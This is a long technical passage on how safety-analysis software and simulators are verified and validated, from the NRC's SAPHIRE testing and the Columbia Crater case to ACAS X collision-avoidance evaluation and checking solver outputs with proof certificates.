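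The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published an unusually detailed account of how Idaho National Laboratory tests SAPHIRE, a fault-tree program it develops for the NRC. SAPHIRE combines fault trees with event trees, which trace the possible outcomes of an initial problem such as a loss of power. Analysts use it to estimate how often a reactor's core might be damaged.

An early NRC check of SAPHIRE version 4.0 found most test results acceptable, but also some differences between what the code should do and what it did. *Testing, Verifying, and Validating SAPHIRE Versions 6.0 and 7.0* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2000) describes a process based on testing. The NRC's account of the next version, *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8*, dates from 2011.

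SAPHIRE received two classifications that are easy to confuse. Idaho National Laboratory's *SAPHIRE 8 Software Independent Verification and Validation Plan* (2009) puts it at "Level 1" under the NRC's own guidelines, a class for technical software that people use in safety decisions. It also has integrity level 1 under a general IEEE standard, but that is the standard's lowest level. The IEEE scale is based on how likely an error is and what its consequences would be. SAPHIRE is tested so carefully because regulators act on its results, although a low rating might seem reasonable for a program that runs on an office computer and controls nothing.

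The developers began by listing the critical tasks in a risk assessment and the functions that perform them. They then wrote scripts that imitate an analyst, opening menus, clicking buttons and comparing the results with expected values. Most of the test models describe real power plants. The tests include these:

| Subject | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Fault trees | Solves the trees and compares the number of cut sets and the total probabilities |
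| Uncertainty | Draws thousands of random values, usually 5,000 from a fixed seed, and compares their spread with the expected one |
| Shared causes of failure | Marks one part as failed and compares the new probability with a manual calculation |
| Large models | Generates up to 2 million accident sequences |
| Repeated runs | Repeats a calculation many times and checks that the result stays the same |
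| The comparison itself | Supplies results known to be wrong and checks that the test system notices |

Of the 105 tests on the list, 100 passed, four failed and one concerned a feature that the developers were withdrawing. One failure was in the inclusion–exclusion calculation, on a demonstration model. The others concerned models with several phases and the combination of rules that modify or sort results. The developers' procedure requires every test to pass before an official release, so the list probably shows the state of the program during development. Beside the inclusion–exclusion result, the developers noted that they would test with a simpler project, but a pass on a simpler model would not explain the original failure.

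Unless otherwise stated, the expected test results came from version 7. Comparing new results with these is a good way to find accidental changes, but it cannot reveal an error present in both versions. The manual calculation for shared causes is stronger evidence because its answer does not come from an earlier version of the program.

The developers did not test the kind of truncation that ignores individual failures below a set probability, because analysts seldom need it on modern computers. They also did not test every way of editing cut sets after the program has found them. A smaller weakness is that the titles of nine uncertainty tests give one random sampling method and their descriptions give another. This is probably a copying mistake, but the documentation does not show which method those tests used.

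Independent reviewers also assessed the project, but they started after development was under way. Idaho National Laboratory found in one assessment that the project's planning failed 11 of 39 criteria, many of them for minor reasons that were easy to correct. In another review, the laboratory's reviewers were most concerned about whether the developers could trace each requirement through to the design and tests. Without a record of these links, a requirement can go untested without anyone noticing.

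All this gives users good reason to trust SAPHIRE's common calculations and shows which less common ones are worth checking by hand. It does not show that an analyst's model of a particular plant is complete.

### Building the analysis from a model of the system

Model-based safety analysis is meant to reduce the mistakes that analysts make when they draw fault trees by hand. Engineers first model each part separately. A computer, for example, might have two states, working and failed, and a rule that it produces an output only if it is working and has power. The engineers then connect the parts as in the design. A program simulates failures of the parts, alone and in combination, and records which failures lead to the top event. It can also generate a fault tree.

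If the engineers connect both avoidance computers to one supply, the program finds {P}. Nobody has to remember to enter the supply as a shared failure, and if the team later adds a second supply, the program can repeat the analysis. But one mistake can affect many results. If the engineers assume that each computer has a backup battery when it does not, every tree that includes those computers will be wrong.

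Much of the aviation work uses AltaRica, a formal language for such models. *Safety Assessment with AltaRica*, by Bieber, Bougnol and colleagues, reports on two studies of Airbus electrical and hydraulic systems that used Cecilia OCAS, a program from the French aircraft maker Dassault. Dassault also used AltaRica models in the safety analysis of the flight controls of its Falcon 7X business jet, which European and American authorities approved in 2007. The approval shows that authorities can accept this kind of analysis, but Dassault's safety analysis is a company document, so an outsider cannot easily judge what evidence the company gave for the tool itself.

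One possible source of evidence is a comparison with an older method. Morel and Chauvet (2007), at the electronics company Thales, set out in *Evaluation Altarica / OCAS autour d'une architecture avionique d'un Regional Jet* to model the avionics of a regional jet and compare the results with an existing assessment that used conventional fault trees. They also wanted to see how model complexity affected computing time. Such a comparison checks the program and the model together. A disagreement shows that at least one analysis is wrong, but two analyses that agree may still share an omission, especially if the analysts worked from the same drawings.

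Checking the model against the real system is harder. In *Toward a validation process for model based safety analysis*, Adeline, Cardoso and colleagues wrote that they knew of no formal testing approach that would ensure a match, and proposed a process for building and validating AltaRica models. More recently, a French project that included Airbus, Dassault and Thales produced IRT Saint Exupéry's *MBSA Modelling guide and validation report* (2023). The project aims to keep the safety analysts' models consistent with the system engineers' models. This should catch design changes that one team makes without the other knowing, but two consistent models can both be wrong about the aircraft.

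Errors in the results matter more when engineers use them to decide which parts must be independent and what assurance level each part needs. If the model omits a connection between two computers, the analysis tool may treat them as independent. The team might then assign a lower level to the software on both, which would also reduce the requirements for the tools that develop and check that software.

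### STPA and the search for false assumptions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard-analysis method that examines how a system is controlled as well as how its parts can fail. Analysts first identify the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw the controllers, the commands each one can give and the feedback it receives. For each command, they consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. On the cargo aircraft, the command to climb might give these results:

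| Way in which the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The aircraft stays level while another approaches on a collision course |
| The controller gives it when it is harmful | The aircraft climbs into the path of another |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The aircraft starts to climb when there is no longer time to avoid a collision |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The aircraft levels off before the other has passed |

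Finally, the analysts look for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to these unsafe commands. Because STPA requires analysts to consider unwanted commands every time, they are less likely to overlook a sudden climb that endangers the aircraft. However, STPA does not calculate probabilities, so it cannot show that a design meets a numerical limit. Mbaye and colleagues note that STPA has begun to appear in hazard-analysis standards but that it is still unclear how it should fit with the traditional functional hazard assessment.

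The method is systematic but mostly informal, and it does not automatically detect contradictions or false assumptions. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, proposed combining it with formal logic and simulation. Their example is a car whose doors should be locked when the car is moving and unlocked when it is not. The controller cannot observe the car's movement directly. It relies on pulses from sensors on the wheels, so the argument for safety is a chain:

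car moving ⇔ wheels turning ⇔ wheel pulses ⇔ lock signal ⇔ doors locked

The symbol ⇔ means that each statement is true exactly when the other is. The link from wheel pulses to the lock signal is the rule that the software must follow. The other three links are assumptions about the car and the road. A logic program checks that the safety requirement follows if all the links hold.

Innes and colleagues then consider what happens when an assumption fails. Two of the resulting scenarios involve a faulty part. In one, the wheel sensors do not send pulses, and in the other, the doors do not respond to the signal. In the remaining scenario, every part works, but the car is moving while its wheels are not turning, as in a skid. The controller registers the car as stopped and unlocks the doors. An ordinary fault tree might miss this scenario because no part has failed.

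The logic shows which assumptions the argument depends on, but not whether they are true. To test them, Innes and colleagues use CARLA, a driving simulator that can vary properties such as tyre friction and the car's weight. They search for conditions in which the wheels stop but the car does not. Finding such a case gives the engineers a concrete scenario to design against, but if the search finds none, the assumption may still be false in conditions it did not cover.

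The work is a proof of concept. The example is very small, and its logic ignores delays between what the sensors detect and what the controller does. Assumptions about people would be harder to test this way. For example, a simulator of vehicle motion could not have shown how a 737 MAX crew would respond to several warnings at once. Even for the car, the search depends on how the simulator represents the road and tyres, since a simulator whose tyres always grip will never produce a skid.

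## Showing that a simulation is close enough to reality

The encounter simulator on the cargo aircraft project could meet all its operational requirements and still calculate that the avoidance function removes 92% of the collision risk when the true figure is 75%. This might happen if the simulated sensors are more accurate than real ones, the simulated traffic is too slow, or the simulated pilots always follow the system's instructions.

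Simulators often model weather poorly. *Coupled Requirements-driven Testing of CPS* (Agrawal, Zech and Vierhauser, 2024) points out that two popular drone simulators, Gazebo and AirSim, offer only steady wind or statistical turbulence that ignores the shape of the surroundings. It adds that simulators omit GPS fluctuations and radio interference, so a drone can pass many simulated flights and still misbehave outdoors.

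Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, expect developers of autonomous vehicles and aircraft to run a large part of their tests in simulation. Before claiming certification credit for those tests, developers must show that the simulator is a trustworthy replica of the real system and its surroundings. They usually do this with a credibility assessment, a structured judgement, based on the simulation's code, data and agreement with reality, of whether people can trust it for a stated use.

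### The steps of a credibility assessment

The team starts by writing down the decision that the simulation will support as a specific question. For example, does the avoidance function prevent at least 90% of near collisions with a single aircraft that has a working transponder (a radio device that reports the aircraft's identity and altitude)? Asking only whether the function is safe would be too vague. The question also determines how accurate the answer must be. If the simulator gives 92%, an error of three percentage points could change the decision, but it would not matter if the requirement were 50%.

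Next, the team verifies the code and the numerical methods. The tests in DO-330 help verify the code, but a program with the right equations can still solve them too coarsely. A common check is to repeat a run with smaller time steps. Suppose the smallest distance between two turning aircraft is 540 feet with steps of 0.4 seconds, 520 feet with 0.2 seconds and 510 feet with 0.1 seconds. The change halves each time, so halving the step again and again should reduce the distance by about 5 feet, then 2.5 feet and so on, for a total of 10 feet. The exact solution is therefore about 500 feet, and a simulator with 0.1-second steps could fail to count some borderline near collisions.

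The team then compares the simulation with measurements. It might fly two aircraft through some of the encounters, with extra vertical separation for safety, and compare the recorded tracks with the simulated ones. Engineers must not have used these flights to adjust the model, because a model will agree with the data it was adjusted to fit. The team should also decide before the comparison how much disagreement it will accept. An average can hide large errors. For example, a simulator that is 200 feet too high on half the flights and 200 feet too low on the other half has an average error of zero.

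The remaining uncertainty comes partly from chance and partly from what the team does not know. In the earlier example, 80 near collisions remained out of 1,000. Chance alone could plausibly have put that number anywhere from about 62 to 98, so the risk reduction is between 90% and 94%. Running more encounters would narrow this range. But suppose the team does not know how quickly other pilots respond, and the count varies from 70 to 160 across the plausible delays. The reduction is then between 84% and 93%, and the team needs better data about pilots to narrow that range, because more runs with the same assumptions will not help.

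Finally, the team states the validated range, which is the set of conditions over which it has compared the model's predictions with real measurements and found them adequate. This might cover other aircraft that climb at up to 3,000 feet per minute, in winds of up to 25 knots. The combinations of conditions matter as well as the limits, because testing fast aircraft in calm air and slow aircraft in strong wind leaves fast aircraft in strong wind untested. Teams sometimes have to use the model outside this range, for example to simulate collisions, which they cannot stage in reality. They then need a separate argument for why the model should still hold.

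### Crater and the loss of Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the damage with Crater, a program that predicted how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. NASA normally used Crater for small debris, such as bits of ice. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

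The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in 2003 that the foam was far larger than the pieces used in the tests behind Crater, which were at most about 3 cubic inches. The engineers' largest estimate of the foam's volume was 640 times that, and the Board's best estimate was 400 times, or about 1,200 cubic inches. If the shapes were similar, even the lower figure makes the foam more than seven times as wide as the largest test pieces.

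Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage in earlier tests and did not allow for the denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were sensible for small debris. But the overestimates came from tests with small pieces, and nobody had shown that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a large one.

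The foam had in fact hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers had a similar model for these panels, based on ice impacts. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and the estimated angle was as high as 21 degrees. But they reasoned that foam would probably not break through because it is less dense than ice. After the accident, investigators fired a piece of foam at a real panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across.

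Reviewing Crater's code would not have prevented these mistakes. A written statement of the range over which Crater had been validated would have shown managers that they had no reliable prediction, which would have strengthened the case for photographing the wing in orbit.

### How rules match the work to the risk

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the accident. The first full version appeared in 2008, and revision B followed in March 2024. Projects judge how critical a simulation is by how bad a wrong decision would be and how strongly the simulation's results influence the decision. Assessors rate the simulation's credibility from 0 to 4 on each of eight factors, including verification, validation, the origin of the input data and the history of the model's use. Project managers and NASA's technical authorities decide what is good enough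 for the decision at hand, as there is no universal pass mark.

ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, applies similar reasoning to medical devices. It defines model risk as a combination of model influence (the weight of the simulation relative to other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The user then sets a goal for each of 13 credibility factors, with stricter goals for higher risk. Crater would have done badly on one of these factors, the relevance of the validation tests to the intended use.

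If the simulator were the cargo aircraft team's only evidence about collision risk, both its influence and the consequence of an error would be high, so the team would need to compare it extensively with real flights. If the team also had many flight tests and a second, independent simulator, each simulator would have less influence, and the team could justify doing less work on each.

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, in force since September 2022, sets binding rules for approving automated driving systems in fully automated road vehicles. A manufacturer that offers simulated tests as evidence must show that its "virtual toolchain", all the models and programs used for those tests, is credible. It must document the toolchain's assumptions and limits, verify the code and calculations, and validate the results against physical tests. The approval authority assesses the toolchain's capability, accuracy,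 correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, has published guidelines that include a similar assessment. Depending on how an error could affect safety, a simulation tool needs a full assessment, no assessment, or whatever the assessor decides. WP.29 then turned to binding rules for automated driving, with adoption scheduled for June 2026.

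| Scheme | What determines the amount of work | Who decides what is enough | Must the model match reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330 | Software level, and whether the tool can insert an error or only miss one | A fixed table gives the level, and each level has fixed objectives | Only as far as the operational requirements demand it |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Consequence of the decision and influence of the results | The project and the technical authority | Yes, as one of eight factors |
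| ASME V&V 40 | Consequence of the decision and influence of the model | The user, subject to the regulator's review | Yes, through several of the 13 factors |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Role of the toolchain in the safety evidence | The approval authority | Yes, through comparison with physical tests |

Tool qualification levels (TQLs) also reflect influence to some extent, since a tool can face stricter requirements under Criterion 2 when a team uses it to drop other checks. But this raises the requirements by only a single step, whereas an assessment under V&V 40 can distinguish a simulator that replaces one test in ten from one that replaces them all. This flexibility makes the outcome less predictable. A developer has an interest in rating a simulator's influence as low, and two honest teams could disagree about the rating. With a TQL, they would at least start from the same list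 of objectives.

### Simulation credit under DO-331

DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, covers software developed from a design model. Engineers may want to count simulations of this model towards the reviews and analyses that DO-178C requires.

The FAA clarifies the conditions in its 2017 circular on airborne software. A developer must identify each review or analysis objective that simulation will satisfy, alone or in combination with other work, and justify in detail how simulation will fully satisfy it. Reviews and analyses must cover the remaining objectives. For example, simulation might show that the avoidance function picks the right manoeuvre in the cases the team runs. It could not show that the model follows the project's modelling standards, because running a model does not reveal how clearly it is drawn.

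Under this condition, a team cannot claim general credit just because it ran a million encounters. But the condition concerns the software, not whether the team's assumptions about other aircraft are true.

### How engineers built and tested ACAS X

The best-documented aviation example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA began developing in 2009. Its predecessor, TCAS, is mandatory on large airliners and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xa is for large aircraft and ACAS Xu is for uncrewed ones. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, standards bodies finished the requirements for ACAS Xa in September 2018, and it gained approval for European airspace in March 2025.

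Near collisions are so rare that recordings contain too few of them to measure how well a system prevents them. Analysts therefore generate artificial encounters from a statistical model of real traffic. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes such a model, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory from nine months of records from more than 120 American radars, covering about 24 million flight hours. The team found where aircraft came close to each other, removed faulty readings, smoothed the tracks, and measured features such as speed, climb rate and turn rate.

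They then fitted Bayesian networks, which are models of how the probability of one feature depends on others. High climb rates, for example, may be more common at some altitudes than at others. To create an encounter, a program first draws an altitude band, an approach angle, speeds and the distance at which the aircraft will pass. It then repeatedly draws changes in climb and turn rates as the encounter unfolds. Each encounter covers roughly the last minute before the aircraft are closest.

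Kochenderfer and colleagues say their model covers only pairs of aircraft with transponders, at least one of which air traffic control is likely to be handling, and is unsuitable for studies of wider traffic flow. The recordings included few uncrewed aircraft, if any. The model should still suit an uncrewed aircraft that controllers treat exactly like a crewed one, but otherwise it needs adjusting. Uncrewed aircraft probably also turn and climb at different rates from crewed ones. The cargo aircraft team would have to extend the model's validated range with their own data.

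#### From a model to a table

ACAS X, like the cargo aircraft, relies on a table that an optimiser calculates on the ground. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the method. Engineers divide all possible situations into up to 10 million states, each with a certain relative height, climb rate and time to a possible collision. They assign a penalty to each bad outcome. A second model gives the probability of moving from each state to the next after each possible piece of advice.

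The optimiser works backwards from the moment of collision. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01, and that two aircraft are at the same height one step before they meet. With no alert, the chance of a near collision is 60%, so the expected penalty is 0.6. If the system advises a climb, the chance falls to 10%, and the expected penalty is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11. The optimiser records "climb" for this state, with a penalty of 0.11. It uses that value to calculate the best advice one step earlier, and continues until it has covered every state. In 2012, an ordinary desktop computer could do the whole calculation in about ten minutes.

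The resulting table is the best possible one for the model, but not necessarily for real air traffic. In one simplified version, the engineers assumed that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. The table therefore gave no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, when a quick pilot might still have avoided it. The version for real aircraft uses a wide range of delays. Because the engineers had also not modelled aircraft that approach parallel runways side by side, an early version of ACAS X issued 10,363 alerts in tests of these approaches, compared with 7,580 from TCAS.

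#### The risk ratio

The standard measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision with the system) / P(near collision without it)

A near collision has the same definition here as in the cargo aircraft simulator's requirements. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, ran both systems on the same encounters, millions of them, from the American model. They separated near collisions that the system failed to prevent from those that it caused:

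| System | Caused by the system | Not prevented | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

ACAS X left 59% less risk than TCAS. The TCAS figures do not quite add up to the total, probably because 1.90% is a misprint for 1.98%, which would fit both the total and the 66% improvement the paper reports for this column.

The discrepancy is larger for TCAS, whose risk ratio in the 2012 paper was 8.96%, about two and a half times the figure of a year later. An established system is unlikely to have improved that much in a year, so the set-up must have differed, either in the encounters or in the assumptions about pilots. The comparison between the two systems is more stable, since ACAS X had roughly half the risk of TCAS in both papers. Estimating an absolute figure, such as the cargo aircraft's 92%, is harder than finding out which of two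 designs is safer.

#### Cross-checks

In the 15-month project that Holland and colleagues describe, the first ACAS X table was already safer than TCAS by this measure, but pilots would have strongly disliked it because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds. The engineers changed the costs and recalculated the table until such behaviour became rare, producing nine versions in total.

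Besides the American encounter model, the developers ran a European one, replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts, recorded in 21 busy areas, and planned flight tests with 12 types of encounter. The replays come closest to real traffic, though some of the recorded pilots may already have been responding to TCAS. The developers also used deliberately difficult encounters, more extreme than any in the recordings.

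Checking the simulator itself is just as important, because a fault in it could affect the results for all these encounters. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's study of TCAS version 7.1 describes simulation capabilities that the laboratory developed to validate an earlier study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. European engineers later built an encounter model from more than 12 million flight hours, and groups in France and the United States examined samples from it with independent simulators. However, even independent simulators may use the same standard assumptions about sensors and pilots.

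In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues proved mathematically in which positions the system's advice is safe, under a precise set of assumptions. Their proof covers every case that fits those assumptions, including cases that no one has simulated.

#### What the usual simulations missed

Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, tested two of those shared assumptions. One concerns altimeters, which can be wrong by 100 feet or more. Analysts usually simulate each encounter once with perfect altimeters, then adjust the final vertical distance to allow for errors. Stroeve instead included the errors in the simulation, so that they could affect the system's advice.

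The usual method often gave a lower risk. For encounters in which aircraft turned but kept a steady vertical speed, it underestimated the probability of a near collision by 5% for TCAS and 39% for a development version of ACAS Xa. This happened because a small error can lead to quite different advice, an effect that adding a small correction at the end cannot reproduce. In one run of an encounter, TCAS told a pilot to level off and climb, and the aircraft passed 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another run, with slightly different sensor errors, it told the pilot to keep descending, and they passed 53 feet apart.

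Stroeve suggests that the engineers may have tuned ACAS Xa using results from the usual method, and so favoured tables that looked good under it. This is speculation, but the same danger arises when a team trains and tests a learning system in a single simulator.

The other assumption concerns pilots, who made more difference than anything else in the study. In the standard model, a pilot always responds after five seconds. To allow for pilots who do not respond, analysts combine two results:

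P = R × P(both pilots respond) + (1 − R) × P(only one responds)

R is the probability of a response. The formula leaves out the case in which neither pilot responds. If each pilot ignores the advice 10% of the time, independently of the other, neither responds in 1% of encounters. In encounters that would otherwise end in a near collision, the risk is at least 1%, even if the system's advice is perfect. With ideal pilots, the risk in Stroeve's simulations was never above 0.4%.

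A non-response rate of 10% may be too low. In 80,955 American encounters in which TCAS advised a climb or descent, pilots responded only 62% of the time. Many of those who did not respond could probably see the other aircraft and knew that it was safe, so the response rate in real emergencies may be much higher. Stroeve's encounters were also artificial, and all took place at about 12,000 feet. They show that the usual method can mislead, but they do not give the true risk for any particular airspace.

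#### Uncrewed aircraft

ACAS Xu is harder to simulate because it can advise turns as well as climbs and also gives earlier guidance on staying well clear of other aircraft. In *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024) simulated 72 encounters between two uncrewed aircraft, both with ACAS Xu, under 15 sets of assumptions about the remote pilots. They ran each encounter once with perfect sensors and ten times with sensor errors.

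When the pilots followed the early guidance in both directions, the aircraft failed to stay well clear in 2.8% of runs with perfect sensors. An extra ten seconds for consulting air traffic control raised this to 9.7%. With sensor errors, the figures fell to 0.8% and 4.2%. In one encounter with quick pilots and perfect sensors, the two aircraft kept weaving and had still not passed each other when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have met. Sensor errors broke this pattern in seven out of ten runs.

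Adding realistic sensor errors did not always reduce near collisions. When the pilots could only turn, and followed both the early guidance and the emergency advice, there were no near collisions with perfect sensors but at least one with sensor errors. Part of the difference may be that there were ten times as many runs with errors. Stroeve and colleagues did not set out to validate ACAS Xu fully, and they expect real pilots and controllers to break up the weaving. Still, a team cannot assume that a simplified simulation overstates the risk.

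The cargo aircraft manoeuvres by itself, so its remote pilot causes no delay, but other aircraft may still have slow or unresponsive pilots. The team also could not simply reuse the evidence for the airliner system. EASA notes in a draft rule that ACAS Xa is the only version shown to be equivalent to the current TCAS in European airspace.

### Experiments with simulators

Research on driving shows that test results can depend on the choice of simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a search program that varied the movements of a car and a pedestrian to find dangerous situations, and it found weaknesses in the detection system with both simulators. But when they ran identical scenarios in the two simulators, the cars and pedestrians moved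 differently, and some tests that revealed a safety violation in one did not do so in the other. Borg and colleagues recommended using several simulators to expose such differences, though finding out which simulator is right requires a comparison with a real car.

A simulator can also give different results when the same test is repeated. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated identical tests in two open-source driving simulators with five test set-ups. Inconsistent results were common and significantly affected automated searches for failures. If an unsafe manoeuvre appears in only 30% of runs, a team that runs the test once has a 70% chance of missing it. Three runs reduce that chance to 34%, and ten to about 3%, provided the team does not dismiss a single failure as a glitch.

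Repeating every test takes a long time, so the researchers trained a program to predict from one run which tests were unreliable. On three of the set-ups, it scored 85%, 82% and 96% on a measure that combines the share of unreliable tests it found with the share of its warnings that were correct. This can save time, but fixing the simulator is better where possible, especially as a qualified tool should be deterministic under DO-330.

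*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares physical tests of a small vehicle with a camera and laser sensor to three other ways of testing the same driving software. These were pure simulation, the real vehicle in simulated surroundings, and a mixture of real and simulated images. The first two simplified important aspects of how the vehicle moves and senses, while the mixture made the images more realistic without making the tests less safe. Because the vehicle was small and stayed on indoor courses, the size of the gap may be quite different for a car on a road. For the cargo aircraft, a similar compromise would be to fly the real aircraft against simulated traffic, which would test its real movements and simulate only the other aircraft.

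Simulation can also help a team decide which inaccuracies matter. In *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the position that a ship's collision-avoidance system receives for another ship, and ran each case 1,000 times. When the ships' paths crossed, the average closest distance fell from 358 metres to about 330 once the typical error reached 8 metres. When the ships met head-on, it fell from 374 metres to about 365, and only with larger errors. A team with these results would concentrate on measuring sensor accuracy in crossing encounters.

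The ships sailed in open, calm water, and Løvoll and colleagues did not base the random errors on measurements of real sensors. Real errors may stay in the same direction for several seconds, which would be harder for the system to smooth out than errors that change at random with each reading. Before using such results to set a requirement for real sensors, a team would have to record those sensors' errors.

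## Checking a tool's output instead of trusting the tool

A team can check each result a tool produces instead of examining the tool itself through qualification or credibility assessment. If the team fully verifies the output, DO-178C does not require it to qualify the tool. This approach works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check.

Suppose one computer on the cargo aircraft must run 20 tasks in every cycle, each with its own deadline. The tasks can run in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. Scheduling programs therefore take shortcuts, which make them fast but complicated. A much simpler program can check the finished timetable by adding up the running times in order and comparing each task's finishing time with its deadline. A fault in the scheduling program may then delay the project, but the checker will reject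 any timetable that misses a deadline.

The team could write a similar checker for the encounter simulator. It would use the aircraft's recorded positions to recalculate how close they came, count the near collisions, and confirm that the log contains every requested encounter exactly once. This would catch miscounted near collisions and missing entries, but not simulated aircraft that turn more sharply than real ones, because the recorded positions would still be consistent with the reported distances.

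Some results can't be checked on their own, such as a report that no timetable can meet all the deadlines or that the software can never issue a certain command. For these, the tool also has to output a proof that another program can check.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A model checker examines a formal model of a system to determine whether a property holds in every state the system can reach. If the property fails, the tool usually produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that engineers can replay to reproduce the violation. If the property holds, most model checkers offer no supporting evidence, according to *Proof Certificates*, a page in the manual of the open-source model checker Kind 2. Kind 2 can support its claim with a certificate, which is a proof that a separate program can check.

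A small example shows what such a proof contains. Suppose the avoidance software has a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one in each cycle and returns to 0 after 3. The counter has room for any value from 0 to 7, and the team wants to prove that it never reaches 7. One approach is to show that it does not start at 7, and that if it is not 7 in one cycle, it is not 7 in the next. The second step fails, because a counter at 6 would go to 7. The real counter never reaches 6 either, but the argument has not established that. A stronger statement, "the counter is never above 3", succeeds:

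- It is true at the start, when the counter is 0.
- If it is true in one cycle, it is true in the next, because 0, 1 and 2 go to 1, 2 and 3, and 3 goes to 0.
- It implies that the counter is never 7.

Finding the stronger statement is hard, and a model checker may try many candidates, but checking the three steps is easy and does not depend on how the tool found the statement. A Kind 2 certificate is a pair (k, φ), where φ is the stronger statement and k is the number of consecutive cycles that the second step assumes. Here k is 1. With k = 4, the original statement would not need strengthening. The counter can reach 7 only through 4, 5 and 6, and no value leads to 4, so four consecutive cycles without a 7 cannot be followed by a 7.

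Proofs could also help with fault trees, where people find it harder to notice a missing combination of failures than a wrong one. The team would use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver would determine whether the top event can occur when none of the listed combinations has occurred. For the two avoidance computers that share one power supply, the list might contain only the failure of both computers. The solver would then find the missing case, in which the supply fails and both computers stop. If the list were complete, the solver would find no such case and could produce a proof that none exists.

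### Errors in solvers and verifiers

Solvers and model checkers are complicated enough that their output needs checking. In *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools*, Tinelli (2015) estimated that the major SMT solvers had 100,000 to 250,000 lines of heavily optimised code. People were still finding bugs in mature solvers, and Tinelli considered it infeasible to qualify them in the traditional way.

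Fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of test inputs, gives an idea of how many bugs a tool has. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (2020), Winterer, Zhang and Su joined pairs of formulas with known answers to make new formulas whose answers were also known. In four months they found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers, and 29 of these were soundness bugs, which can make a solver give a wrong answer. In a year-long campaign, the same researchers changed the operators in existing formulas and compared the solvers' answers. Developers confirmed 819 bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, and had fixed 685 by the time of publication.

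These counts don't measure how often a solver would fail on an aircraft project, because fuzzers generate strange formulas that such a project might never need. Many of the bugs also made the solver crash, and a crash can't be mistaken for a proof. But 184 bugs that produce wrong answers, in programs that many other verification tools rely on, are a good reason to check the answers.

Programs that verify neural networks have similar problems. They typically try to prove that no small change to an input, such as a slightly brighter image, can change the network's decision. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou et al., 2024) tests them on networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual searches do not find. Any verifier that declares such a case safe is wrong, and the test exposed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical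 Error* (Jia and Rinard) also presents inputs that fooled a network although a verifier had declared it robust for them, because the verifier had not accounted for rounding errors in the calculations. A proof checker would not necessarily help here, since a proof about exact arithmetic can be valid and still not apply to the network as a computer runs it.

A small solver can be qualified directly. Airbus used Alt-Ergo, a solver with only about 10,000 lines of code, to help verify software for its A350. According to Tinelli, the qualification took two or three person-months. The team wrote a 65-page description of the qualified parts, disabled all other features and ran about 600 tests. The work led to a complete code review and some improvements, but the team would have to repeat the qualification for any later version.

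### Qualifying Kind 2 or qualifying its proof checker

Wagner and colleagues tried both approaches on the same task. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the agency commissioned the study, with encouragement from the FAA, because formal methods tools had rarely gone through qualification. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the work from 2014 to 2016 with the University of Iowa, whose researchers develop Kind 2. The qualification was simulated, so no authority had to accept the result.

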